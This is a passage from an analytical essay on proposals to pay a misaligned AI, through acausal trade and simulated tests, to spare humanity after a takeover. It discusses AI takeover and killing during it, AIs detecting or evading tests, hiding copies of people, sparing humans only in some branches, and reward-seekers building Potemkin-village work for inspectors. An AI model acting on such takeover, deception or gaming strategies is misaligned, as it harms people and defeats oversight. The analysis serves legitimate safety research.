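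In the third row, the AI runs uploads, even though sparing Earth would also leave it better off than refusing the bargain. It would gain a net 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by sparing Earth and 2.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ by running uploads. For the bargain to secure Earth, the extra it offers for Earth over uploads must exceed the extra resources the AI would give up by sparing it.

At Matolcsi's prices, the payers would offer five times as much for Earth as for uploads, and the second and third rows keep that ratio. The payment for Earth would then have to be 1.25 times its extra cost over uploads. The more the payers valued uploads relative to living people, the higher that multiple would have to be. If they valued uploads at nine tenths of living people, the payment would have to be ten times the extra cost.

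Greenblatt thinks a realistic payment is between a billionth and a ten-millionth of all resources. With these costs and a five-to-one ratio, a payment near the bottom of that range would lead the AI to run uploads, while one at the top would easily be enough for it to spare Earth.

The AI's choice also depends on the weight of the branch that the party making the offer is in. Suppose that party offers a ten-millionth for Earth and a fifth of that for uploads. The AI spares Earth if the branch's weight is above about one in 81, chooses uploads if it is between about one in 20,000 and one in 81, and refuses the bargain if it is lower.

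Matolcsi thinks a ten-millionth of the universe would be easy to raise. He imagines the universe divided equally among everyone alive. Eighty people could then cover one part in a hundred million, his figure for a year's delay with rival aliens, by giving up their whole shares. A small minority who cared strongly about living bodies could therefore cover a premium of that size.

He also compares the payers to a child who promises to spend a hundred-millionth of any adult wealth on action figures. The adult would probably keep the promise, since it costs so little. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai doubts the comparison. Extra money matters less and less to people today partly because they run out of good ways to use it. Future utilitarians who spend resources directly on what they value would not run out, so giving up a hundred-millionth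 would be a much greater sacrifice for them.

Wei Dai is discussing whether anyone would offer anything at all, but the point applies even more to the extra resources needed to spare Earth. By the estimates above, a trading partner who mainly wanted minds to survive could secure that with about a thousandth of the resources needed to spare Earth. Only one who cared about the difference between those outcomes would offer the rest.

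A premium could also reward the wrong thing. Suppose the AI's bargaining partners offer extra for people who live in bodies on a green planet, but don't require that it be the original planet or that people live there without interruption. The AI could then scan everyone, use up Earth, and later grow new bodies on a new Earth. This would take hardly more resources than the scans alone and would earn the full reward. To get the present population left alone, the partners would have to make that a condition of the reward and offer enough to compensate the AI for the delay.

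### Whether to expect scans or living people

Those who expect humans to be kept as scans argue mainly from the resources that living bodies would use. One respondent to Redwood Research's notes supposes that an advanced computer could perform 10³⁵ operations a second for each kilogram of its mass, and that a person would need 100 times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort. Keeping one person alive for one second would then use matter that could have performed about 10³⁹ operations, which the respondent estimates would take all the computers that existed at the time three billion years. The respondent concludes that nobody should expect people to survive a misaligned takeover except as uploads.

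Under the same assumptions, eight tons for each of eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. Computers of that kind would be extremely powerful, and the AI could build them out of almost any other matter.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI would care about the share or the absolute amount. Another respondent argues that a billionth of the reachable universe still contains whole galaxies, about fifteen on Ord's figures. An AI that cared slightly about people would still have better uses for them. The respondent compares this AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples.

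Greenblatt replies that by a small motive he means a willingness to give up a small share of whatever one has, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He points out that people often have such motives, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no such motive. His critics answer that we should expect this kind of AI, because a habit of ignoring scale would make a powerful mind worse at many other things.

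Greenblatt also expects the survivors to be living people rather than scans. He argues that keeping people physically alive doesn't take many more resources, and that much of the motivation for saving them would be to give them what they want. Most people would strongly prefer to stay in their bodies. Whether the extra resources are negligible depends on the AI's goals. For a paperclip maximizer, fifteen galaxies' worth of paperclips is never negligible, however many galaxies it already has. Such an AI would let people keep their bodies only if it got enough extra in return.

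The argument works much better for other kinds of AI. One with limited goals would lose little by giving up its last fifteen galaxies, so almost any premium would be enough. One that cared a little about people's wishes, in the way Greenblatt describes, would need a smaller premium or none. These AIs might let people keep their bodies even if their trading partners had set their offers carelessly.

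The prediction of scans assumes instead that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, or nearly so, that it has no regard of its own for what people want, and that the other parties to the bargain offer little extra for living bodies. Impatience would make scans more likely. Greenblatt warns that a small motive to spare people would fail in an AI that would lose much more than a millionth of everything it valued by waiting a month. An AI could lose that much without being very impatient by human standards. If it valued things 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4 percent in a month, or 4,000 times as much. A group of AIs racing one another to expand would face a similar problem if the first to slow down for people lost a large part of its share. In either case the AI would need a much larger incentive to spare Earth, and might not even pause to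 make scans.

In the discussion below the notes, Greenblatt gives about a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gives about a 75 percent chance that trade would provide enough incentive to spend that much, provided that AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. A ten-billionth is a hundred times what uploads would need. At Ord's rate, it would cover a delay of about six months, or less than four days with rival aliens. So even if Greenblatt is right, people might survive but lose Earth.

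One of his respondents thinks uploads would appeal to an AI that didn't yet know who its buyers were. It could trade them with the widest range of beings, and could always rebuild the solar system later for a buyer who wanted one. It would lose only the buyers who insisted on the original, which the respondent considers an oddly specific demand, but that is roughly what the human buyers Matolcsi has in mind want. The AI could also scan living people later, but it could never undo the destruction of Earth. If it mainly wanted to keep its options open, it would leave people alive for as long as it could accept the delay.

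The same respondent doubts that most people who understood the choice would refuse to be uploaded, or that they should. An AI might decide that it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought. If the parties bargaining for human survival came to agree, they would offer less extra for keeping people in living bodies, and even an AI that wanted to please everyone might choose to upload them.

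## Which terms could be enforced

An extra reward for keeping people in living bodies works only if those offering it can find out whether the AI has done so. They can observe an AI, and grant or withhold its reward, only in the branch where they live, so they can't check on an AI that has taken over base reality in another branch. If that AI knows that its world is real and that nobody can predict what it does there, it can break any term without losing anything.

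Payers could get around this by running test simulations, so that an AI in base reality has to allow that they might be watching. They could also try to predict what the AI does in its own branch and pay accordingly, which would influence the AI if it knew they could. Tests and predictions protect people at different times, and neither protects them well during the takeover.

### Tests that the AI can't tell from reality

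In Matolcsi's test, the AI must rewrite its code before it makes itself much more intelligent, so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people. The payers' own AIs examine the new code, and the payers hand over the planets only if the code is sound.

An AI in base reality that can't rule out being in a test has the same reason to rewrite its own code, and the new code will still bind it once it is sure that nobody is watching. From then on, people's safety depends on how well it wrote that code.

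Writing such code may be very difficult. Matolcsi admits that the AI would more or less have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He would let it take as long as it needed, but until it finished, it could not build smarter successors, start settling space or run enormous computations. The payers would treat any of these as an attempt to find out whether its world was a simulation. A young AI would therefore have to solve a problem its makers had failed to solve, without first becoming much smarter.

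*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a young AI may sincerely promise something and still fail to bind the smarter AI it becomes, much as few adults feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four. The essay adds that humans today could not tell a sound commitment from a lie or an honest mistake.

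The payers' AIs could probably spot a mistake in the code, but they would examine the code only in tests. A test gives an AI a reason to bind itself but doesn't teach it how. If AIs of this kind tend to make some subtle mistake, the payers will find it in test after test and withhold the planets. The AI in base reality will make the same mistake, and nobody will find it until a successor harms people.

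Whoever runs the simulations also has to keep the AI from noticing any difference between a test and reality. Matolcsi suggests simulating some civilizations less competent than ours, so that an AI that met hopelessly disorganized humans could not conclude that humans never succeed anywhere. More drastically, the simulators could tamper with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances. An AI in base reality that reached a low estimate would then have reason to distrust that estimate. Matolcsi is not sure that such tampering would be ethical.

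An AI might find it easier to tell a test from reality if the people running the tests act ethically. Matolcsi wants every being in the tests to end up glad to have existed, so he would not knowingly create a permanently miserable AI. Such an AI could therefore infer that its world was real and that it could kill everyone without losing a reward. He accepts this gap because he thinks the rule matters more and considers such an AI unlikely.

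After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that AIs should accept the offer if the tests are convincing. He still thinks it would be hard to deceive a superintelligence about where it is. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he says those making the offer could avoid most of the deception by hiding near a real alien civilization that was about to build a dangerous AI and watching what the AI did.

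Lucius Bushnaq suggested that a victorious AI might run simulations to reassure its younger self. These would also weaken the tests. Suppose, as before, that the branch where humans succeed has a weight of one in a hundred and that they run a thousand tests. An AI that has just taken over should think it has about a 91 percent chance of being in a test. If victorious AIs each simulate their own early days ten thousand times, without rewarding mercy, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

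This would reassure an AI that acted only on where it probably was. It would not affect an AI that based its decisions on expected paperclips, because that AI would gain nothing from its behaviour in the extra simulations and would still lose the humans' reward if it killed people. Unfortunately, Matolcsi proposed running many tests mainly to influence the first kind of AI.

### Prediction instead of inspection

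Game theorists have studied how agents can cooperate by reading each other's plans. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz considered games in which each player submits a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the other before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

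Suppose two prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma each hand in a program that stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and informs otherwise. Both programs stay silent, and each prisoner serves two years under the sentences used in *If Anyone Builds It*. If one prisoner switches to a program that always informs, the other program no longer finds a copy of itself and also informs, so the prisoner who switched serves three years. Neither prisoner gains by switching, even though they play only once and nobody punishes them afterwards.

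Two strangers are unlikely to write identical programs, so later researchers looked for programs that could recognize a cooperative partner in other ways. Researchers at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published one called FairBot in 2014. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

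Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version uses simulation instead of proof. The program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its response. Without the small probability, two of these programs would simulate each other forever. If the probability is one in a hundred, the simulations stop after about a hundred rounds on average, and both programs cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs of this general kind.

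In the bargain, an AI's trading partners would reward it if they predicted that it would spare people, and the AI would spare people if it predicted the reward. Nobody would have to watch the AI, and its partners' prediction could cover its conduct in five hundred million years as well as in its first week.

However, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that every ordinary equilibrium in pure strategies remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, since those programs can ignore each other. If the payers never pay and the AI always kills, neither side can do better by changing only its own rule.

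Greenblatt also raises a problem of timing in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. An AI has to give up the most for people during the takeover and just after it, when it may still be poor at predicting what distant strangers would do. If so, its early choices wouldn't depend on theirs, and because both sides would know this, no trade would take place. Greenblatt thinks a clear and binding commitment by humanity might solve this problem, but people in other branches would have to make similar commitments.

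Matolcsi's tests don't require the AI to predict as well as mutual prediction does. It only has to suspect that someone may be watching. Tests are therefore better suited to enforcing terms about what the AI does early, and mutual prediction to enforcing terms about what it does once it is very intelligent.

### What payers could check after the takeover

The ban on killing people once the AI is in control is the easiest term to enforce. The bargaining partners who run a test see every death as it happens, before they have given anything in return. The AI is still young at this stage and least able to tell whether its world is real. It would also gain little from killing people except an earlier start on its expansion, and Matolcsi can't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina, for example, would help an AI take over.

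Permanence is harder to enforce, because the simulators can't wait a billion years before giving the reward. They have to look at the commitment in the AI's code and judge whether it will last. They could run some tests for centuries to see whether the commitment held, but the AI would want to settle space by then, so they would have to simulate a far larger world convincingly. Meanwhile, an AI in base reality would grow surer that it was not in a test. If its commitment failed then, only mutual prediction could restrain it. The AI would have to realize that an AI disposed to turn on people later would never have earned the reward.

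Payers could see how people lived in the first months and what rules the AI had written for the future, but not how those rules worked after a thousand years of unforeseen events. Even the early evidence might be incomplete. For ethical reasons, Matolcsi would prefer the people in his tests to be volunteers playing a part, or beings that act like people but feel nothing. Volunteers could say whether they found the conditions bearable, but they would know that they could leave, and beings that feel nothing could reveal little about suffering.

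An AI could also leave people free on Earth while it ran copies of them elsewhere, to experiment on or to sell, and the people on Earth would never know. One commenter imagines an AI torturing simulated humans for information, and suggests offering it a planet if it gets nearly the same information without causing suffering. In a test, payers could search every computer the AI had built, but an AI that wanted secret copies could store the scans harmlessly and wait until it had settled other stars. A ban on such copies would therefore have to be part of its rewritten code, and a commitment not to harm "the humans on Earth" might not cover them. Payers who relied on prediction would need to foresee everything the AI did anywhere, not only how it treated Earth.

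### Deaths during the takeover

Payers could count deaths during a simulated takeover as easily as deaths after it, but they could not offer enough to prevent the deaths during it.

Suppose killing a large number of people would raise the AI's chance of gaining control by 0.1 percentage points. For an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, that increase is worth a thousandth (10⁻³) of everything it could reach. The payment at the top of Greenblatt's range is 10⁻⁷, ten thousand times smaller. If the payers' branch and the AI's have equal weight, the prospect of losing the whole payment would stop the AI only if the killing raised its chances by less than 0.00001 percentage points.

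Matolcsi's proportional deduction would have even less effect. An AI that killed 800 million people would lose a tenth of its 10⁻⁷ payment, or 10⁻⁸. To outweigh a gain of 0.1 percentage points, the payers would have to put a thousandth of all their resources at stake. If everyone alive had received an equal share of the universe, eight million people would have to give up their shares, compared with 800 for a payment of 10⁻⁷. Greenblatt agrees, in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, that changing an AI's plans for the takeover itself would take much more than a ten-millionth.

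The calculation is different for an AI that mainly wants to survive. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is in a test, and that, under Matolcsi's terms for such AIs, killing people would reduce its chance of surviving the test from 50 to 25 percent. Killing them would then lower its overall chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points. If killing them also made it 0.1 points more likely to win, and so survive, in base reality, it would gain only 0.09 points overall. It should therefore avoid killing, provided that those running the test punish deaths during the takeover as well as needless deaths after it.

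*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. In its main example, an AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of about $394 to a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. Such an AI might never rebel if its developers offered to pay it, although the argument fails for an AI that is almost certain to win.

If a risk-averse AI did rebel, payers would need to penalize it differently. An AI that is nearly satisfied with $394 will hardly care whether it receives ten planets or one, so deducting planets for each death would not deter it. The same penalty would fail with a paperclip maximizer because the deduction would be too small. For the risk-averse AI, payers could instead reduce the chance that it received anything at all.

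Greenblatt's estimates in Redwood Research's notes suggest how much this gap in the bargain matters. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. He separates three causes.

| Cause | Deaths short of extinction or including it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | About a 25% chance that a large share of people die, and about 30% of people die on average | 15% |
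| An AI that actively wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | About an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Greenblatt combines these into the 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another quarter of humanity to the expected death toll. He counts people as dead if the AI uploads them against their considered wishes.

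He calls the notes low-effort, and the numbers are guesses that already allow for some chance that a trade protects people. On these numbers, a successful bargain could prevent most of the deaths from industrial expansion, because a small incentive is enough to make an AI work around people. If it did only that, the takeover would still kill about a quarter of humanity on average, or two billion people.

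Greenblatt thinks the share of people killed could be anywhere from almost nobody to a majority. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill because it would find it harder to win, and several failed attempts by different AIs could kill many people before one succeeded. An AI might also spare people for its own reasons, such as needing human allies until it could manage without them. That could save far more lives during the fighting than the promise of ten planets.

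### Sparing people in a few branches, or only for a while

An AI might try to earn the reward by sparing people only some of the time. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares suggests that an AI that learned of the offer might toss quantum coins and let humanity live in only a tiny share of branches. If it spared people only when ten coins all came up heads, they would survive in one branch in 1,024, and the AI could truthfully claim that humans were still alive somewhere.

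The AI would gain nothing by tossing coins to decide whether to spare people if payers ran many tests and judged each by its outcome. It would spare people in one test in 1,024, so its payment, costs and profit would all be 1/1,024 of what they would be if it always spared them. An AI that found the bargain worth accepting would therefore do best to spare people every time. Payers could also rerun a test from just before the toss and make the coins land differently.

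Parties who relied on prediction to enforce the bargain would need to predict the share of branches in which an AI would spare people, and reward it in proportion. If they asked only whether it would ever spare people, an AI that did so in one branch in a thousand would get the full reward. Almost everyone would die while the parties believed that the bargain had worked.

The AI could also keep everyone alive until it was intelligent enough to decide whether the bargain was real. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, points out that an AI could put off killing people until it was able to run powerful simulations of its own, and kill them then if the trade proved worthless.

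Greenblatt replies that most of the sacrifice comes before the AI is very intelligent, when its industry has to work around a living population. An AI unsure whether the offer is genuine could still find that sacrifice worthwhile. Suppose it would lose a billionth of its resources by keeping people alive until it could decide, and a genuine offer would be worth a ten-millionth in a branch of equal weight. It should wait if it thought the chance that the offer was genuine was above one in a hundred. Greenblatt notes that it could wait at a far smaller loss by killing everyone and keeping scans of their brains.

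Matolcsi's test rules out waiting, because the AI has to commit first. A commenter called gb adds that it must commit even before gathering evidence about whether humans were clever enough to have succeeded elsewhere. Under mutual prediction, the AI can wait, because two superintelligences can take as long as they like to work out what each other would do. People would be safe while the AI was thinking, but would have no assurance about what it would decide.

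### Whether the payers would keep their promise

The AI has to trust the payers too. Shlegeris had advised Matolcsi against a firm promise, but Wei Dai went further and argued that such a promise was impossible, because nothing anyone does now would bind people after superintelligence arrives, so the AI can't know whether they will pay.

Matolcsi agrees that he can't bind his future self. He wants to make the promise because he expects his motives to change, and he describes it as his current self yelling at his future self. He is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up ten distant planets to prevent that seems trivial. A million years after a happy outcome, he might be a total utilitarian with no one left to fear for, and decide that the planets had better uses.

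Wei Dai asks why the future self should listen. Parfit's hitchhiker raises a similar question. A driver rescues a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach town, but once he is in town, he no longer needs her help. Soares says he would pay because, when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He says this has nothing to do with having committed himself. Payers who think this way would reward AIs without having promised anything.

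But the payers' position is stranger than the hitchhiker's, because the people they would save are in another branch. Updateless decision theory, developed by Wei Dai, could recommend paying, because agents who use it follow the plan they would have chosen before learning which branch they were in. When asked why a future self would follow the theory, Wei Dai said that a future self would do so only if it still thought the theory correct, and that he no longer fully endorses it himself.

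Greenblatt considers promises largely unnecessary. People who care about humans in other branches will still care after they have won, and can decide then to compensate the AI. If so, the AI needs to predict what those people will value, and an old promise is only weak evidence of that. The commenter avturchin argues that an AI with no idea whether they will compensate it should put the chance at one half, and that this would be high enough.

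Doubt about whether the payers will pay affects the AI's decision in the same way as a low weight for their branch. On the earlier figures, if the branches had equal weight, the AI would spare Earth if it put the chance of payment above about one in 80, and would run uploads if it put the chance above one in 20,000. Between those two figures, people would lose their bodies and their planet but could still survive as uploads.

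Avturchin's estimate of one half might also include a more specific doubt, that future people could keep the general promise but stop caring about the difference between living people and uploads. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they will keep the promise, and only a one-in-fifty chance that, if they do, they will still offer more for sparing Earth. On the same figures, the full premium for Earth is 8 × 10⁻⁸, so the expected premium is 0.5 × 0.02 × 8 × 10⁻⁸, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is less than the 10⁻⁹ or so that the AI would give up by sparing Earth, so it would upload everyone. People today who want Earth spared might do better to explain why they care about living bodies than to repeat that they intend to keep the promise.

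Humans could also show that they keep promises to AIs. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that developers pay their AIs small, regular sums and build a long record of doing so. An AI that later took over would have seen that record, and could treat it as evidence about whether payers it would never meet would keep their promises. The evidence would be imperfect, because developers who pay their AIs get useful work in return, while the payers in the bargain get nothing in their own branch.

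### AIs that respond to distant rewards

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, bears on whether an AI would respond to an offer of this kind at all. It discusses AIs that mainly want to do well in training and evaluations, for example by getting a high score on the current task. It argues that current AIs' misbehaviour increasingly resembles this, and that such AIs might respond to remote incentives, meaning rewards from people or AIs with no access to the project that built them.

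Some of these AIs might be very easy to reward. An AI that wants a high score has no use for ten planets, but the people running a test control the score and could raise it using almost no resources. If the AI cared only about its current task, the testers would have to raise the score before the task ended, because the AI would ignore any later reward.

An AI that behaves well only to earn a reward would also focus mainly on what the payers could check. Redwood Research compares the work of such AIs to a Potemkin village, with an impressive front and little behind it. In a test, such an AI might write a commitment that looked sound to the inspectors but contained an error they were unlikely to find. It might treat people well in public places and neglect them elsewhere. To prevent this, the inspectors would need to be far more capable than the AI, and the AI would need to know that they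 were.

Other parties could offer rewards just as easily. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the possibility that some of these AIs would expect future AIs to take over and then reward them for helping. It also mentions the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's suggestion that even a short-sighted AI might come to believe it was in a simulation. Both ideas are speculative, but like the bargain, they rely on AIs responding to distant rewards.

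Redwood Research therefore suggests that developers try to produce AIs that respond only to incentives from the developers. If that worked, outsiders would find it much harder to recruit one for a takeover. If the AI took over anyway, it would also have less reason to care about an offer from humans in another branch. An AI that still responded to distant rewards would spare people only if it thought the most important rewards came from someone who wanted those people alive.

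## Who the buyers are and what they want humans for

The buyer decides what the AI delivers. So far the buyers have mostly been people like Matolcsi, who want their fellow humans left alone. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares doubts that such people would make the best offer. He thinks a coalition of kind, distant aliens is more likely to do so, and that aliens the AI meets as it spreads through space are even more likely buyers. Each of these buyers would know different things about us and would probably ask for something different.

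### Human branches, near and far

The best-informed buyers would live in branches that split from ours a few years before the takeover. Most of them would be the same individuals as the victims, with the same memories up to the split, and would know by name the people they wanted to save. They would make the trade because they had narrowly escaped the same fate. They would probably ask for the outcome Matolcsi describes, in which these particular people stay alive and go on with their lives.

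Soares objects that hardly any such buyers may exist. If our civilization turns out to be nowhere near able to control its AI, then nearly all branches that differ from ours only by a few recent accidents will have failed too. Branches that split off fifty years ago have a better chance, because chance events that far back change who is born, but their survivors have far more lost Earths to consider and less reason to pick ours. The widest group, all evolved life, includes many survivors but also an enormous number of doomed populations.

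Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that the outcome is so firmly fixed five years ahead, and suggests that a war over Taiwan could halt chip production, or that El Salvador could legalize experiments on designer babies that turn out to work. Greenblatt tries to set a lower bound on the odds that humanity succeeds. Greenblatt assumes that Soares's life's work lowers the chance of a takeover by one in ten billion, because if it did much less, Soares should perhaps be doing something else. Whether Soares was born depended on tiny quantum events about 35 years ago, and events just as small could have produced another person as useful. So humanity should succeed in at least one in ten billion of the branches that split then. For a split ten years ago, chance might only have given Soares an extra week of work, which reduces the lower bound to one in ten trillion.

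These floors average over our uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Soares answers that he works for the sake of worlds that only look unsalvageable. If ours really is doomed, the average is a poor guide to its neighbours. I would not judge the bargain's prospects by either man's figure, but their disagreement greatly affects which buyers would be left.

People may not identify with even their closest counterparts in other branches as strongly as the argument needs. Soares once watched a friend toss a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat. The friend lost and mourned that the treat would now go to a different person in another branch. People who so quickly come to see their other selves as different people might not give up planets for them.

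Humans in more distant branches would know what people in general need, but those in a branch that split off 200 years ago would have no record of anyone alive today. They might still give up resources to help, out of sympathy or because they remember being in the same danger. They would have less reason to insist on particular individuals, so they might accept any free human population, including one that the AI bred after the takeover.

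The buyers could avoid spreading their resources too thinly by holding a lottery. Soares imagines that one branch in a billion is competent and survives. Its people could toss thirty quantum coins to choose one of the billion lost civilizations and spend a millionth of their resources on it. Every AI would then have a small chance of receiving a large share. The total would still be a billionth of a millionth, or 10⁻¹⁵, of what the AIs control.

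Human buyers would also face competition. An AI in another doomed branch might offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if our AI turned one of its own into staples. Matolcsi expects few such rivals to bid much for Earth in particular, because they don't want to protect anything here.

### An insurance pool of civilizations

To make up for the shortage of surviving relatives, Greenblatt proposes sharing the risk with aliens. He imagines three planets, each with a civilization that has an even chance of losing control to its own AI. The inhabitants would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. Each civilization agrees that if it wins, it will pay the AIs on the losing planets to spare their people, provided that those people would have done the same. The agreement cuts each civilization's chance of dying from one in two to one in eight, because its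 people die only if all three civilizations lose.

That figure depends on the three outcomes being independent. If controlling AI is too hard for civilizations of this kind, all three will lose control and none will be left to bargain. Soares suspects that failures are correlated in this way. Greenblatt replies that the pool can work with few winners. He thinks that even if the problem proves very hard, Soares should expect more than one in a thousand of the civilizations that now look about as competent as ours to keep control.

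They also disagree about whether the winners would contribute. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks healthy strangers to share the cost of treatment, on the grounds that they would have agreed to before anyone was examined. The strangers can answer that they don't smoke. In Greenblatt's version, people join at age ten, before anyone has started smoking. A winner that followed updateless decision theory would then contribute. Soares replies that an offer that lapses if you think about it too hard is like a contract that lapses if you read the small print. He expects competent civilizations to find better insurance, for example against rogues at home who might launch an AI too early and whose wishes would be much easier to work out.

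Greenblatt replies that nobody has to be tricked. Soares himself gives humanity some chance of success, which Greenblatt puts at about 15 percent, so humans who join the agreement might have to honor claims as well as make them. This seems right, but it shows only that the agreement is attractive before the outcome is known. The winners' willingness to honor it still depends on their decision theory.

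If every buyer offers a millionth of what it owns, the offer is worth roughly a millionth times the weight of the winners, as a share of the AI's own resources. By comparison, Greenblatt estimates that sparing Earth takes up to 10⁻⁹ of those resources and running uploads takes about 10⁻¹².

| Who pays | Weight of the winners | Worth of the offer | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans 75 coin flips away from success | 1 in 4 × 10²² | About 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | Nothing |
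| Humans who split off 10 years ago | At least 10⁻¹³ | At least 10⁻¹⁹ | A new Earth later, if the AI already had scans |
| Humans who split off 35 years ago | At least 10⁻¹⁰ | At least 10⁻¹⁶ | The same |
| Distant humans, one branch in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | The same |
| A pool of civilizations like ours | At least 10⁻³ | At least 10⁻⁹ | Uploads, and perhaps Earth |
| All evolved life | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ | Earth |

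The weights in the first and fourth rows are Soares's illustrations, and the others are Greenblatt's. Someone more hopeful about AI can ignore the first four rows. If humans succeed in even a tenth of the nearby branches, a millionth of their resources is worth about 10⁻⁷ to the AI, a hundred times what Earth requires. On the pessimistic figures, only a group of buyers that includes aliens can offer enough to keep people alive. Soares accepts that evolved life might win 1 percent of the time but doubts that it would spend a millionth of its wealth on strangers rather than on creatures more like itself.

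If the pool included aliens, its other members would know little about us except that we would have joined. Another commenter points out that the member acting for humanity would be the friendly AI we might have built, since humans can't identify or predict alien partners. That AI could say exactly what its people wanted, but it doesn't exist in the branch where they need saving. The other members would have to infer what it would say, and might ask for what they themselves would want.

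Soares's worry about a gift of freedom and a "wish-budget" applies here even if the aliens mean well. A species whose members never wished for anything rash would see no danger in granting wishes. Humans granted wishes could destroy themselves or one another, or alter their own minds until little of the original person remained.

By the end of the exchange, Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to secure human survival. As a wild guess, he gave insurance a 35 percent chance of mattering under his own view of the risk from AI, and 20 percent under Soares's.

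### What Soares conceded, and the sale to aliens

Soares raised another objection to distant buyers but later withdrew it. He argued that they would have to work out which civilizations had really existed and died, among a vast number that merely looked plausible. He compared this to working out how a gas was once squeezed into the corner of a box after it has spread out. It is easy to describe an arrangement of the particles that looks right, but very hard to find one that would return to the corner if run backwards. Every yes-or-no question that the buyers could not answer would halve the amount they could direct to the right AI, so fifty such questions would divide it by about 10¹⁵.

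Matolcsi answered that the buyers don't need to identify our AI, because the AI is just as ignorant. Suppose evolved life keeps control half the time, and runs two test simulations each time it does. An AI that knows only this should think it has a two-in-three chance of being in a test. Learning that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its maker is called Sam Altman gives it no reason to change that estimate if it can't tell whether such details are more typical of real worlds or simulated ones.

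The two could not settle the point in public, so Matolcsi offered a $100 bet that judges would decide. While they were drafting the terms in private, Soares conceded that convincing tests should persuade AIs to accept the offer. His argument about identifying the right AI had been wrong, because AIs as a group end up controlling more by accepting, as long as the AIs in the tests want the same range of things as real ones.

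He did not concede that people would get what Matolcsi wants. He argues that if the buyers can watch real aliens instead of simulating a world, they don't need to hide. If they hide, they wait to see whether an AI gives its makers one star, and pay it two if it does. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers another. Either way, the AI gains one star and its makers receive one.

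A hidden test and an open sale would secure the same number of stars for humans, but they may not protect living people equally well. An AI that fears a hidden test has a reason to leave living people alone from the start, whereas an AI that expects an open sale only needs something to sell, which could be stored brain scans. Matolcsi's estimate of the distance to the nearest expanding aliens implies that the AI would not meet them for at least 50 million years, but the scans would last that long. Matolcsi therefore still wants some simulated tests, which would also protect people if the AI discovered that there were no friendly aliens within reach.

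Aliens who met the AI would trade with it in the ordinary way. They could examine the scans before buying them, and might come to know more about each person than any relative did. That knowledge would not make them kind, and they might want people as company, research subjects or performers for a ritual, and might alter them to suit their tastes. Soares concludes that whatever future we get is likely to be "weird rather than nice", though he mainly expects oblivion after a takeover and considers this his second guess.

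Soares's reason is that such purchases would mostly express the buyers' own values. Humans who say they would rescue a murdered alien species rarely add "but only if it would have rescued us". They would do it out of kindness, so the result would depend on what they considered kind. Aliens acting from their own motives would be just as free to choose the result. After talking to Matolcsi, Soares accepted that the share of aliens bound by something like a contract is not vanishingly small, but he still expects the aliens' whims to matter a lot.

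A reader who replied to Redwood Research's notes argues that aliens could be very kind without buying our survival, because they might think a trillion happy beings elsewhere made up for our absence. They would buy it only if they regretted the loss of humans in particular. The reader gives trade with aliens, near or distant, a 5 to 10 percent chance of motivating an AI to keep humans alive. Greenblatt is more hopeful because a tiny fraction of possible buyers could offer enough, even if most have better uses for their resources.

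Greenblatt also mentions in his notes that someone might offer the AI something in exchange for holding humans as a threat against whoever cares about them, which would probably be worse for the humans than death. He considers this unlikely because it is unclear why anyone would take such an interest in a powerless group.

### Selling the same people more than once

Greenblatt argues in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that rival buyers need not exclude each other, because uploads can be copied without using up resources. If one alien civilization wanted humans for rituals and another wanted to give them a pleasant retirement, the AI could sell copies of the same eight billion people to both. Buyers with kind intentions would get their copies even if the others were much richer.

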